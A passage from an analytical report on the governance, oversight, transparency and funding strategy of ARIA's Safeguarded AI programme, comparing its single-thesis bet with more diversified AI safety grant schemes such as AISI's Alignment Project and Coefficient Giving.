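Ammann intends to return to physical systems once the tools are good enough, working first on distributed software and embedded devices, then on energy, transport and medicine. She may issue another applications call in 2027. The programme ends that December, and Dalrymple had allowed 12 to 15 months for the pilots alone, so the call would come too late for a serious physical trial within the programme.

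At the rates planned for the second phase, keeping one physical project going would have cost between £2.1 million and £4.2 million, a reasonable price for a direct test of the idea on which ARIA founded the programme. ARIA may still get such a test if the extra money for HASH pays for a supply-chain product with a proven limit on its risk.

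## Who can check or stop a programme director

The decision to give up that test didn't need a minister's approval, and no outside body could have prevented it. Parliament set ARIA up to work this way. A programme director answers to ARIA's chief executive, and hardly anyone else can overrule either of them on research.

### What ministers and auditors can do

The *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* does not mention programme directors, but it gives ministers some powers over ARIA as a whole. Ministers can demand information from ARIA, but they can give it orders only for reasons of national security. They also appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive board members, and non-executives must outnumber executives on the board. The chair appoints the chief executive for no more than five years at a time, and ministers can veto the choice only on security grounds.

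A science minister who thought Safeguarded AI was a waste of money couldn't order ARIA to close it, but could replace the chair or offer ARIA less money in future. Ministers may also attach conditions to ARIA's grants, and the Act doesn't limit what those conditions can cover. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) promises that ARIA, not ministers, will choose the programmes, but it creates no legal powers or duties. ARIA's freedom therefore depends partly on ministers choosing not to interfere.

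ARIA and DSIT were due to revise that agreement by January 2026. In June 2026 the government's web page for it, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), showed no change since April 2023. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that by late July peers were questioning the government about its decision to disband DSIT. ARIA's sponsor is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

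Under the Act, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. This tolerance of failed science doesn't extend to careless administration. The framework agreement calls for ordinary caution about legal and operational risks, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, told MPs that ARIA had no appetite for financial risk. So ARIA can lawfully spend £59 million on guarantees that never work, and failure alone is not evidence that a director chose badly. An auditor would have to ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the director knew at the time, for example whether Dalrymple had good reason to open the £18 million call when he did.

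The Treasury approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA doesn't need permission for each programme. When ARIA needs cash, its finance staff ask the department's finance staff and explain what the money is for, but the department doesn't review the programmes at that point. Kit Malthouse, an MP, summed up the arrangement as "no questions asked". *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2025) records Clifford and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, describing it at a hearing in September 2025.

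The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits ARIA's accounts every year. That audit can show that ARIA spent its money properly, but not that the projects it funded were sensible. The auditor can also investigate value for money, and has a right to see the papers of ARIA and the teams it funds. The sponsor department has a right to see all of ARIA's records too, so either could read the reviews and rejected bids. The National Audit Office doesn't seem to have published a value-for-money investigation of ARIA so far.

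The first compulsory review of ARIA's performance is due in 2032, more than four years after Safeguarded AI ends. The department can ask for an earlier one, but needs ARIA's agreement. Ministers can't dissolve ARIA before 2032.

### Who decides inside ARIA

A director who wants to launch a programme publishes a draft thesis, collects criticism and then asks for a budget. The chief executive decides whether to approve it. Gur told the MPs that he had also approved every major funding decision, after the director had run a review.

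He expected to turn down at least one of the six or seven programmes then in preparation. The approval process may have improved the plans, but all eight of ARIA's first directors, including Dalrymple, were given programmes. Clifford had once feared that only four would produce one.

The board can direct the chief executive. In practice, Clifford said, it debates how much risk the agency should take and stays out of programmes and projects. He thought ARIA would be much less successful if the board got involved in them. ARIA also has well-known advisers, including the head of Google DeepMind, whom Gur described as "signals to talent". They have no say in decisions and see no confidential information.

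Outside reviewers have some influence over which teams get money. Gur was proud of cases in which a reviewer argued for the most distinguished applicant and the director chose a junior researcher whose idea suited the thesis better. Choosing by fit with the thesis helps prevent reputation from counting for too much, but it also means that a reviewer who thinks the thesis is wrong has no vote on it.

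Directors review their projects every quarter and rate them red, amber or green. One of Dalrymple's colleagues moved to close two projects within six months of launching a programme. Funded teams have accepted this in advance, since ARIA's (2024) standard contract defines their work as research carried out "at the direction of" the agency. According to Dalrymple's account to ARIA, only he, his technical specialist, the chief technology officer and Gur were involved in cancelling the entire £18 million competition.

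Yoshua Bengio was probably the person best placed to challenge Dalrymple from inside the programme. He joined as scientific director in August 2024 to advise on science and strategy, and in 2025 he was available to meet the teams preparing bids for the machine-learning award. By June 2026 ARIA's programme page did not list him among the staff or give an end date for his role. Bengio had the standing to tell Dalrymple that a method would not work. But he had co-written the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, so he was unlikely to question the whole approach, and he never had authority over funding.

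### Conflicts of interest

Directors may not fund anything in which they could appear to have a financial interest, or any project they could appear to be competing with. In the June 2025 machine-learning call, Dalrymple said that directors and reviewers had to withdraw from selection decisions about anyone with whom they had a real or apparent conflict of interest.

Malthouse asked what would stop a director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur replied that ARIA was still writing that policy and hoped to take it to the board about four weeks later. He did not expect any of the first directors to leave for at least 18 months. By then, ARIA had committed about £450 million to research programmes.

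When MPs examined the ARIA bill in 2021, a witness cited fixed terms as part of the protection against favouritism. Fixed terms also cause the problem that Malthouse raised. A director whose job ends on a known date has to find another, and the organisations most interested in the director's expertise are often those they have funded.

The most public conflict concerned ARIA's chair, Clifford. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to work for Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They decided he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company and did not share ARIA's information with it. His appointment by Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote of a "clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety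 and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work.

The safeguards lasted five days, according to Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026). The resignation did not satisfy Onwurah, who said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. During that time ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage this way. McDonald did not answer directly but asked officials to look at ways of strengthening the process.

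Safeguarded AI now relies on general-purpose models of the kind Anthropic sells, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models with its tools. A chair employed by Anthropic would therefore have had an interest in the programme. There is no sign that Clifford used his position to influence it. The board's distance from individual programmes would have made that difficult, although the chair appoints the chief executive, who approves programmes.

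### What MPs and peers have asked

The September 2025 hearing was mostly friendly. Onwurah asked Gur about a press report that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years. He replied that he had expected this, because the first programmes had committed about £400 million to be spent over three to five years.

Allison Gardner pressed Gur on who could stop a project, referring to ARIA's research on cooling the climate, which had caused a public backlash. That programme has an oversight committee of international experts who can see all the project information and review the proposals ARIA intends to fund, but they have no power to stop anything. Gur argued that a committee with that power would become conservative and settle for whatever all its members could accept. The experts can voice concerns in public at any time without asking ARIA, which gives them some influence because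 ARIA would have to respond. ARIA's programme page lists no similar committee for Safeguarded AI.

Late in the hearing, Gur offered Safeguarded AI as an example of research on AI assurance. He described a project in which the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca were studying how AI could safely control medicine manufacturing. No MP asked about the £18 million award, for which applications were due in four weeks. Dalrymple and his colleagues abandoned the award within weeks of the hearing. The MPs had one morning for the whole agency, which is too little time to examine the assumptions behind any single call.

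Peers have concentrated on whether Britain benefits. In September 2026, Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked Kathleen Fisher, Gur's successor, why most of ARIA's "activation partners", which help turn its research into businesses, were American. She answered that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

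### When the director steps back

ARIA announced on 30 April 2026 that Nora Ammann would take over from Dalrymple. It gave little explanation of the timing, saying only that he had launched the programme, established its technical foundations and decided to become its technical advisor. It said it chose Ammann because she had in effect been running the programme alongside him, knew the funded teams and had a clear idea of what should come next. ARIA normally recruits directors through an open call, but it did not say whether it had considered anyone else.

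The change of director caused little disruption. The tooling teams kept their contracts, money and objectives, and Dalrymple remained available to explain what he had meant. Most of the large changes came earlier, while he was still director, including ARIA's decisions to cancel the machine-learning award and drop the second phase of physical applications. A programme built on one person's vision seems most at risk when that person changes his mind, because nobody else has the standing to defend the original plan.

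Choosing an insider kept the work going but made a fresh look at the programme less likely. Ammann had publicly defended guaranteed safe AI against its critics. An outsider might have asked whether the programme still needed a new mathematical language now that AI systems were doing so well with Lean. But they might also have spent six of the remaining 20 months learning the subject.

Fisher had led HACMS, DARPA's programme on verified software, but Dalrymple proposed turning Safeguarded AI towards verified security software before she became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he named a verified firewall as his leading idea and called her "our incoming CEO". Her appointment could therefore have influenced him, though nothing published suggests that it did.

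Fisher was in charge when ARIA opened the £20 million cybersecurity call in May. Few people are better able to recognise a weak proposal for verified software. She may also be less inclined than a sceptic to ask whether ARIA should fund it, and ARIA's conflict-of-interest rules don't cover that sort of sympathy.

Dalrymple and Gur have left the posts they held when the programme began, and Clifford has resigned from his. Fixed terms stop people from clinging to a failing idea, but they also mean that someone else will have to account for the results in 2027, relying heavily on what the original decision-makers wrote down.

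### What an outsider can find out

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to ask a public body for the information it holds. ARIA is exempt, although DARPA is subject to the American equivalent. Members of Parliament raised concerns about the exemption in 2021, according to a House of Lords briefing on the ARIA bill. People can still send requests about ARIA to its sponsor department, but ARIA doesn't have to supply information for the answers. The department also has little need to collect details of ARIA's programmes, because it doesn't decide which ones go ahead.

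ARIA must answer requests for environmental information, and a minister told the House of Lords in July 2025 that ARIA publishes all its replies. Little information about Safeguarded AI is likely to count as environmental.

| Stage | What ARIA publishes | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the programme | Each version of the thesis | The budget request and any objections inside ARIA |
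| Choosing teams | The calls, with their criteria and timetables | Rejected bids and reviewers' assessments |
| Paying them | The funded teams, and a register of awards | Which programme some of the payments belong to |
| Following progress | Whether a theory project is active or closed | Quarterly ratings and the reasons for closing a project |
| Judging success | General aims | The measures agreed with each team |

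Even the published records are not always reliable. In its spending plans for early 2025, ARIA (2025) listed a £1 million competition lasting three and a half months as the second phase of the machine-learning work, but that sum and length were those of the first phase. Parliament often gets no more information than the public. When asked in May 2026 which projects ARIA was running, the minister named a few fields and referred the questioner to ARIA's website (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026).

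Clifford defended the exemption by pointing to how much ARIA publishes voluntarily, and argued that an agency with a legal duty to answer requests but a secretive culture would be worse. That is probably true, but an agency can have both the legal duty and an open culture, and one that already publishes most things would have fewer requests to answer. Staff time is a better argument for the exemption, because a steady flow of requests would take up a much larger share of it at a body with 86 employees than at a large department. Confidentiality also lets reviewers be blunt and lets applicants describe unpublished ideas without revealing them to competitors.

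The case for giving directors so much freedom is stronger. Dominic Cummings, who had promoted the agency while he was an adviser in Downing Street, wanted a few people to be responsible for it, outside ministers' control. According to James Tooze, of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, Cummings saw little point in creating ARIA unless it worked very differently from UKRI. The cancelled award shows the advantage of this freedom, because a conversation and a phone call were enough to stop ARIA from committing £18 million to work that Dalrymple no longer believed in. A committee that had spent a year designing the competition might well have awarded the money anyway.

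A director can decide alone and still publish the reasons afterwards. ARIA did much of this for its climate-cooling programme. After people became worried, it released the successful proposals and the contracts, and the research carried on. Safeguarded AI would benefit from similar openness. Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen no team for the £18 million because AI was advancing so fast. The teams' plans may also have been weak, but outsiders can't tell because ARIA hasn't published any of them.

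Rejected applicants have a fair claim to privacy, but ARIA has a much weaker case for keeping the measures of success private. It could publish what each team has promised, and by when, on the day the work starts without slowing anyone down. Outsiders could then see whether a director had later made a target easier. When Dalrymple relaxed the goal for the application projects in August 2024, they could see the change because both versions were in public documents. They cannot check the targets in each team's contract this way.

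## One designed vision against a spread of bets

ARIA put £59 million into one design while other funders spent comparable sums on dozens of AI safety projects that had little to do with one another.

### What similar money paid for elsewhere

The closest British example is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs with money from governments, charities and AI companies. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Researchers in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications, and AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Two of the funded projects can succeed independently of each other. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives and information could keep AI systems under control. In the other,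 two Stanford researchers are testing a training method with more predictable results.

AISI also runs smaller schemes. It gave 20 teams a total of about £4 million to study how AI might disrupt systems such as healthcare and energy grids (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security (UK AISI, *Grants*).

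One of the largest philanthropic calls was Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

| Scheme | Money | Awards | Topics | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m over four years | At least 45 | One thesis, with work from category theory to cybersecurity | About three months from the opening of the theory call |
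| Alignment Project | £27m | 60 | Many fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science | About seven months from launch to announcement |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 a project | Not fixed in advance | AI security, with other topics welcome | Up to about ten weeks |
| Open Philanthropy's call | About $40m | Not fixed in advance | 21 areas of technical safety | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months after a full proposal |

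ARIA did not choose its teams unusually fast. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant there needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, so a funder with many projects can still rely on the judgement of very few people. ARIA's freedom mattered more when it wanted to stop something, as it did with the machine-learning award.

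Safeguarded AI is also small compared with private funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than four times the programme's total budget.

The programme is a much larger part of British public funding, but it is hard to say how large. It accounts for £59 million, or about two-thirds, of the combined £90 million for the programme, the Alignment Project and the 20 systemic safety grants. The £90 million includes private and foreign money in the Alignment Project but excludes the Challenge Fund, anything UKRI pays for, and AISI's own staff, who do much of its research. If ARIA's £59 million is spread evenly over four years and added to AISI's entire 2025/26 budget of £66 million, the programme's share of the total is about 18%.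 The two-thirds figure is a better guide to how much ARIA mattered to researchers outside government seeking grants.

### Whether anyone else would have paid

ARIA requires each programme to aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", according to the first page of Dalrymple's thesis. The main argument for a designed bet is that some useful work is too unfamiliar, or too scattered across fields, for an open call to bring it together.

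Open Philanthropy's list somewhat supports that argument. Formal verification was not among the 21 areas. In the nearest entry, Open Philanthropy sought ways to use a network's internal structure to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by random sampling. That addresses the same weakness in testing that troubled Dalrymple, but it needs no world model or proof. Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. A mathematician with an idea about Petri nets would have had little reason to apply, although Open Philanthropy was open to proposals outside the list.

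Timing also helps ARIA's case. When ARIA opened the theory call in April 2024, AISI had not yet delivered any grant scheme, and the Alignment Project was 15 months away.

The individual theory projects are harder to defend on these grounds. The average award was about £160,000, well within the range of both the Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund. Filippo Bonchi's project at Pisa, on "monoidal coalgebraic metrics", could have gone to an ordinary mathematics funder. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe had published on neural certificates by 2021, in a paper on Ammann's reading list, so they did not need ARIA to interest them in the subject. A separate group matched their 2025 certificate within a month.

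An open call seems much less likely to have produced the common language or the platform, because both needed someone with the money and authority to make separate teams fit their work together. ARIA's intervention therefore mattered most for the part of the tooling that has been slowest to appear. The best measured results, however, came from researchers who would probably have done similar work anyway.

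The move into cybersecurity further weakens the argument that the programme funds neglected work, since Dalrymple had left verified software out of the 2024 applications call because people already accepted its value. ARIA can still argue that nobody else was paying small teams to verify production software in eight-week sprints. That would set its work apart by speed and cost, but the field already had funders.

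### When a shared premise helps

The usual objection to a concentrated programme is that its projects can all fail for the same reason, but this shared dependence can also be an advantage.

Suppose a funder can pay for ten projects, each with a 20% chance of success. The projects in one portfolio are unrelated, while those in another all depend on a premise that has a 30% chance of being true. If the premise is true, each project succeeds with probability two-thirds, independently of the others, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project's overall chance is still 0.3 × 2/3 = 20%.

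| | Ten unrelated projects | Ten projects with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one success | 89% | 30% |
| Chance of at least five successes | 3% | 28% |

A funder who wants at least one good new safety method should spread the money across unrelated projects. But if the goal is a machine with five working parts, unrelated projects will almost never supply them all. Dalrymple was trying to build a whole system, since no single part of his gatekeeper would make a power grid safe.

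The argument for funding a single thesis depends on the parts being worth far more together than apart. That was true of the gatekeeper, but it has been less true of the programme since 2026, because a verified firewall is useful even if the theorists never finish their language. As ARIA moved towards products that work separately, it had less reason to keep all the money on one thesis.

The programme suffered a correlated failure because Dalrymple underestimated how fast frontier AI would advance. That one mistake undermined both the machine-learning award and the second phase of physical applications. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also came to expect powerful AI sooner, but that organisation has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. At ARIA, every technical area depended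 on the same timetable.

The damage to the programme was smaller than in the example, because the faster AI progress that made the machine-learning award look unnecessary also made it more likely that formal proofs would become easy to produce.

A spread of grants can also have a hidden common risk. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If those go badly, grants for interpretability and red-teaming could shrink together, even though the research is different. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. ARIA gets its money from the Treasury, so it is much less exposed to the fortunes of the companies whose products it is trying to make safe.

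### Fitting the work to the thesis

Researchers who need money will describe their projects in whatever terms the funder likes, so if the funder backs only one thesis, they will all describe them to fit it.

The project titles on ARIA's website show the influence of the programme's thesis. Alex Kavvos at Bristol leads "Event Structures as World Models", and Sam Staton at Oxford leads "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI". At least six of the 22 theory titles mention categories or category theory. Some of these researchers may have turned to a new problem because of ARIA, and others may have retitled existing work. The titles alone aren't enough to tell which, and the answer probably varies by project.

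Open calls also steer applicants. Open Philanthropy marked its favourite topics and those with a high bar, and it advised applicants who had a choice to avoid the high-bar topics. AISI's staff worked with shortlisted Alignment Project applicants on their plans and budgets. But a researcher who disliked one of Open Philanthropy's areas had 20 others to consider, while a mathematician who thought world models were a mistake had no obvious place in ARIA's programme.

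The funder learns less if every team has to accept the programme's premise to get a grant, because none then has much reason to show that it is false. The Alignment Project can fund two teams with incompatible views of how to make AI safe and see which does better. ARIA did ask theory applicants to compare alternative approaches, but within the same general framework. It could have remedied this cheaply by paying a small team to look for the conditions under which guaranteed safety can't work.

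The two cancellations suggest that ARIA could resist the temptation to keep paying for a plan because it has already spent so much on it, which is another common worry.

Tooling is harder to defend, because its budget grew by 75%, from about £24 million to about £42 million, before anyone had published the common language. Faster progress in AI may well have justified the increase, but people who had lost two parts of their plan would also be likely to put more money into the part they had left. A public comparison of the new platform with Lean before the increase would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

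### Who came into the field

ARIA did bring in people whom AI safety funders rarely reached, most of whom a machine-learning laboratory would not have hired. Besides Kavvos and Staton, the theory teams include Amar Hadzihasanovic in Tallinn, who works on Petri nets, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who are developing a logic for verified machine learning. The sociotechnical teams come from economics, law, policy, social science and practical philosophy.

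Not all of the researchers were newcomers. Vanessa Kosoy's project was on "learning-theoretic AI safety", at a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, and Abate and Giacobbe already worked on proofs about neural networks. The category theorists were the clearest newcomers, and ARIA's money gave some of them their first practical reason to work with specialists in control and verification. Capucci and Myers's paper on combining stability proofs is an example of what such collaboration can produce.

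ARIA doesn't seem to have published any figures on whether these researchers will stay. Most of the theory projects are still active, but that shows only that the researchers are still being paid. Whether they stay will become clear after 2027. Two of the project leads are independent researchers with no university salary, and the Topos Institute's British branch gets most of its money from ARIA.

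Their prospects are mixed. Coefficient Giving writes that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, which should help anyone willing to adapt. The outlook is less certain in Britain, where researchers can't always count on a second round even from an open call. AISI announced in February 2026 that the Alignment Project would take new applications that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar scheme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

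### The institutes that came afterwards

By late 2026, several new organisations were working on mathematical or safe-by-design approaches to AI. There is little evidence that ARIA's programme led to them, though it would be a considerable success for ARIA if it had.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, has the closest connection. Bengio advised Safeguarded AI as its scientific director. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles the gatekeeper's division between a powerful proposer and a trusted checker. But LawZero's two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and its checker is a trained model rather than a small program for checking formal proofs.

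Bengio might have founded LawZero without Safeguarded AI. His interest in quantitative guarantees predates the programme, so he may have joined ARIA and founded LawZero for the same reason. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that has given more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects, has also backed his safety research. The Alignment Project, a fund backed partly by ARIA, gave LawZero a grant, so some of ARIA's money may have reached LawZero.

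The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has aims that sound even more like Dalrymple's. It wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and to meet them with mechanisms they can analyse before deployment. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded RESI with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. The founders share Dalrymple's view of the limits of testing.

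They took their approach from cryptography, however. People once invented codes and fixed them when others broke them. Researchers then defined security exactly and built systems that meet those definitions under stated mathematical assumptions. Goldwasser, who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, helped bring about that change decades before ARIA existed. The influence is easier to see in the other direction, since Ammann's reading list includes a paper Goldwasser co-wrote on models that prove their own answers correct. Goldwasser and Bengio also both sit on the Alignment Project's advisory board, so these groups had many ways to share ideas outside Safeguarded AI.

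Coefficient Giving funds two other newcomers. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced his Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, and it will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI, for rigorous research on alignment.

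Advances in AI are a simpler explanation for this wave than ARIA's example. RESI plans to use AI agents to write and check proofs, and Resolution hopes to automate part of alignment theory. In its post, Coefficient Giving attributes its increased spending to faster AI progress and the prospect of new donations, and does not list ARIA as a reason.

ARIA still chose its theorists before most of this money appeared. Being early has some value even if nobody followed, because some of those theorists now have two years' experience of applying their mathematics to safety. But the new money makes the argument that the field is neglected, which was strong in 2024, a much weaker reason to extend the programme beyond 2027. The case for an extension would have to rest on what the newcomers don't appear to be building, such as shared world models and tools for power grids.

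### How much of the bet ARIA could still change

By early 2026, about two years after Dalrymple published his thesis, ARIA had withdrawn two large sums before signing contracts for them. One was the £18 million for machine learning. The other was the £8.4 million planned for the second phase of applications. Together they make up this share of the budget:

(18 + 8.4) / 59 = 26.4 / 59 ≈ 45%

The share is 44% if we use £8.2 million, the other figure in the applications call. Both calculations count only the money that ARIA chose to redirect. Dalrymple had also planned second phases worth £2.9 million for theory and sociotechnical work, and had left about £2.2 million unassigned. If all of that money was still uncommitted, ARIA could have redirected about 53% of the budget.

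ARIA had this freedom because it had divided the money into stages. Suppose that in 2024 the work the £26.4 million was meant to fund had an even chance of being out of date within two years. Signing the contracts at the start would then have wasted £13.2 million on average. ARIA avoided that loss by waiting, but applicants lost time and the physical applications could no longer be demonstrated in full.

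Other funders also release money for concentrated bets in stages. Resolution will receive $108 million of its $160 million grant in any case, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The conditional money can only change Resolution's size, whereas ARIA could give its uncommitted money to different people for a different job. Even small grants in a wide portfolio can have stages, as AISI's Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears against milestones.

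Staging lets a funder change course, but the funder still needs another approach to fund. ARIA's new priorities, tooling and cybersecurity, both depend on AI making formal models and proofs much easier to produce. If ARIA had instead learned in 2026 that people could not write trustworthy specifications, it could have saved the £26.4 million, but no team inside the programme would already have been working on interpretability or better training methods. ARIA would have had to start that work from scratch with less than two years left. After the same finding, AISI would have lost a few of its 60 projects and continued the rest.

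In the ten-project example, nearly all the benefit of testing the shared premise comes from being willing to abandon it. Suppose the funder pays for five of the projects that share the premise, and then finds out for certain whether it is true. If it is false and the funder simply keeps the other half of the money, the chance of at least one success stays at 30%. If the funder instead spends that half on five unrelated projects, the chance rises to about 77%, close to the 89% for a portfolio that was spread out from the beginning.

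A programme director hired to pursue a thesis is badly placed to move money away from it. Someone above the programme would have to do that, or other funders would have to be backing different ideas already. ARIA's support for the Alignment Project means that Britain's public money for AI safety doesn't all depend on Dalrymple's premise. That makes £59 million for a single vision easier to defend, as long as AISI keeps funding the alternatives.
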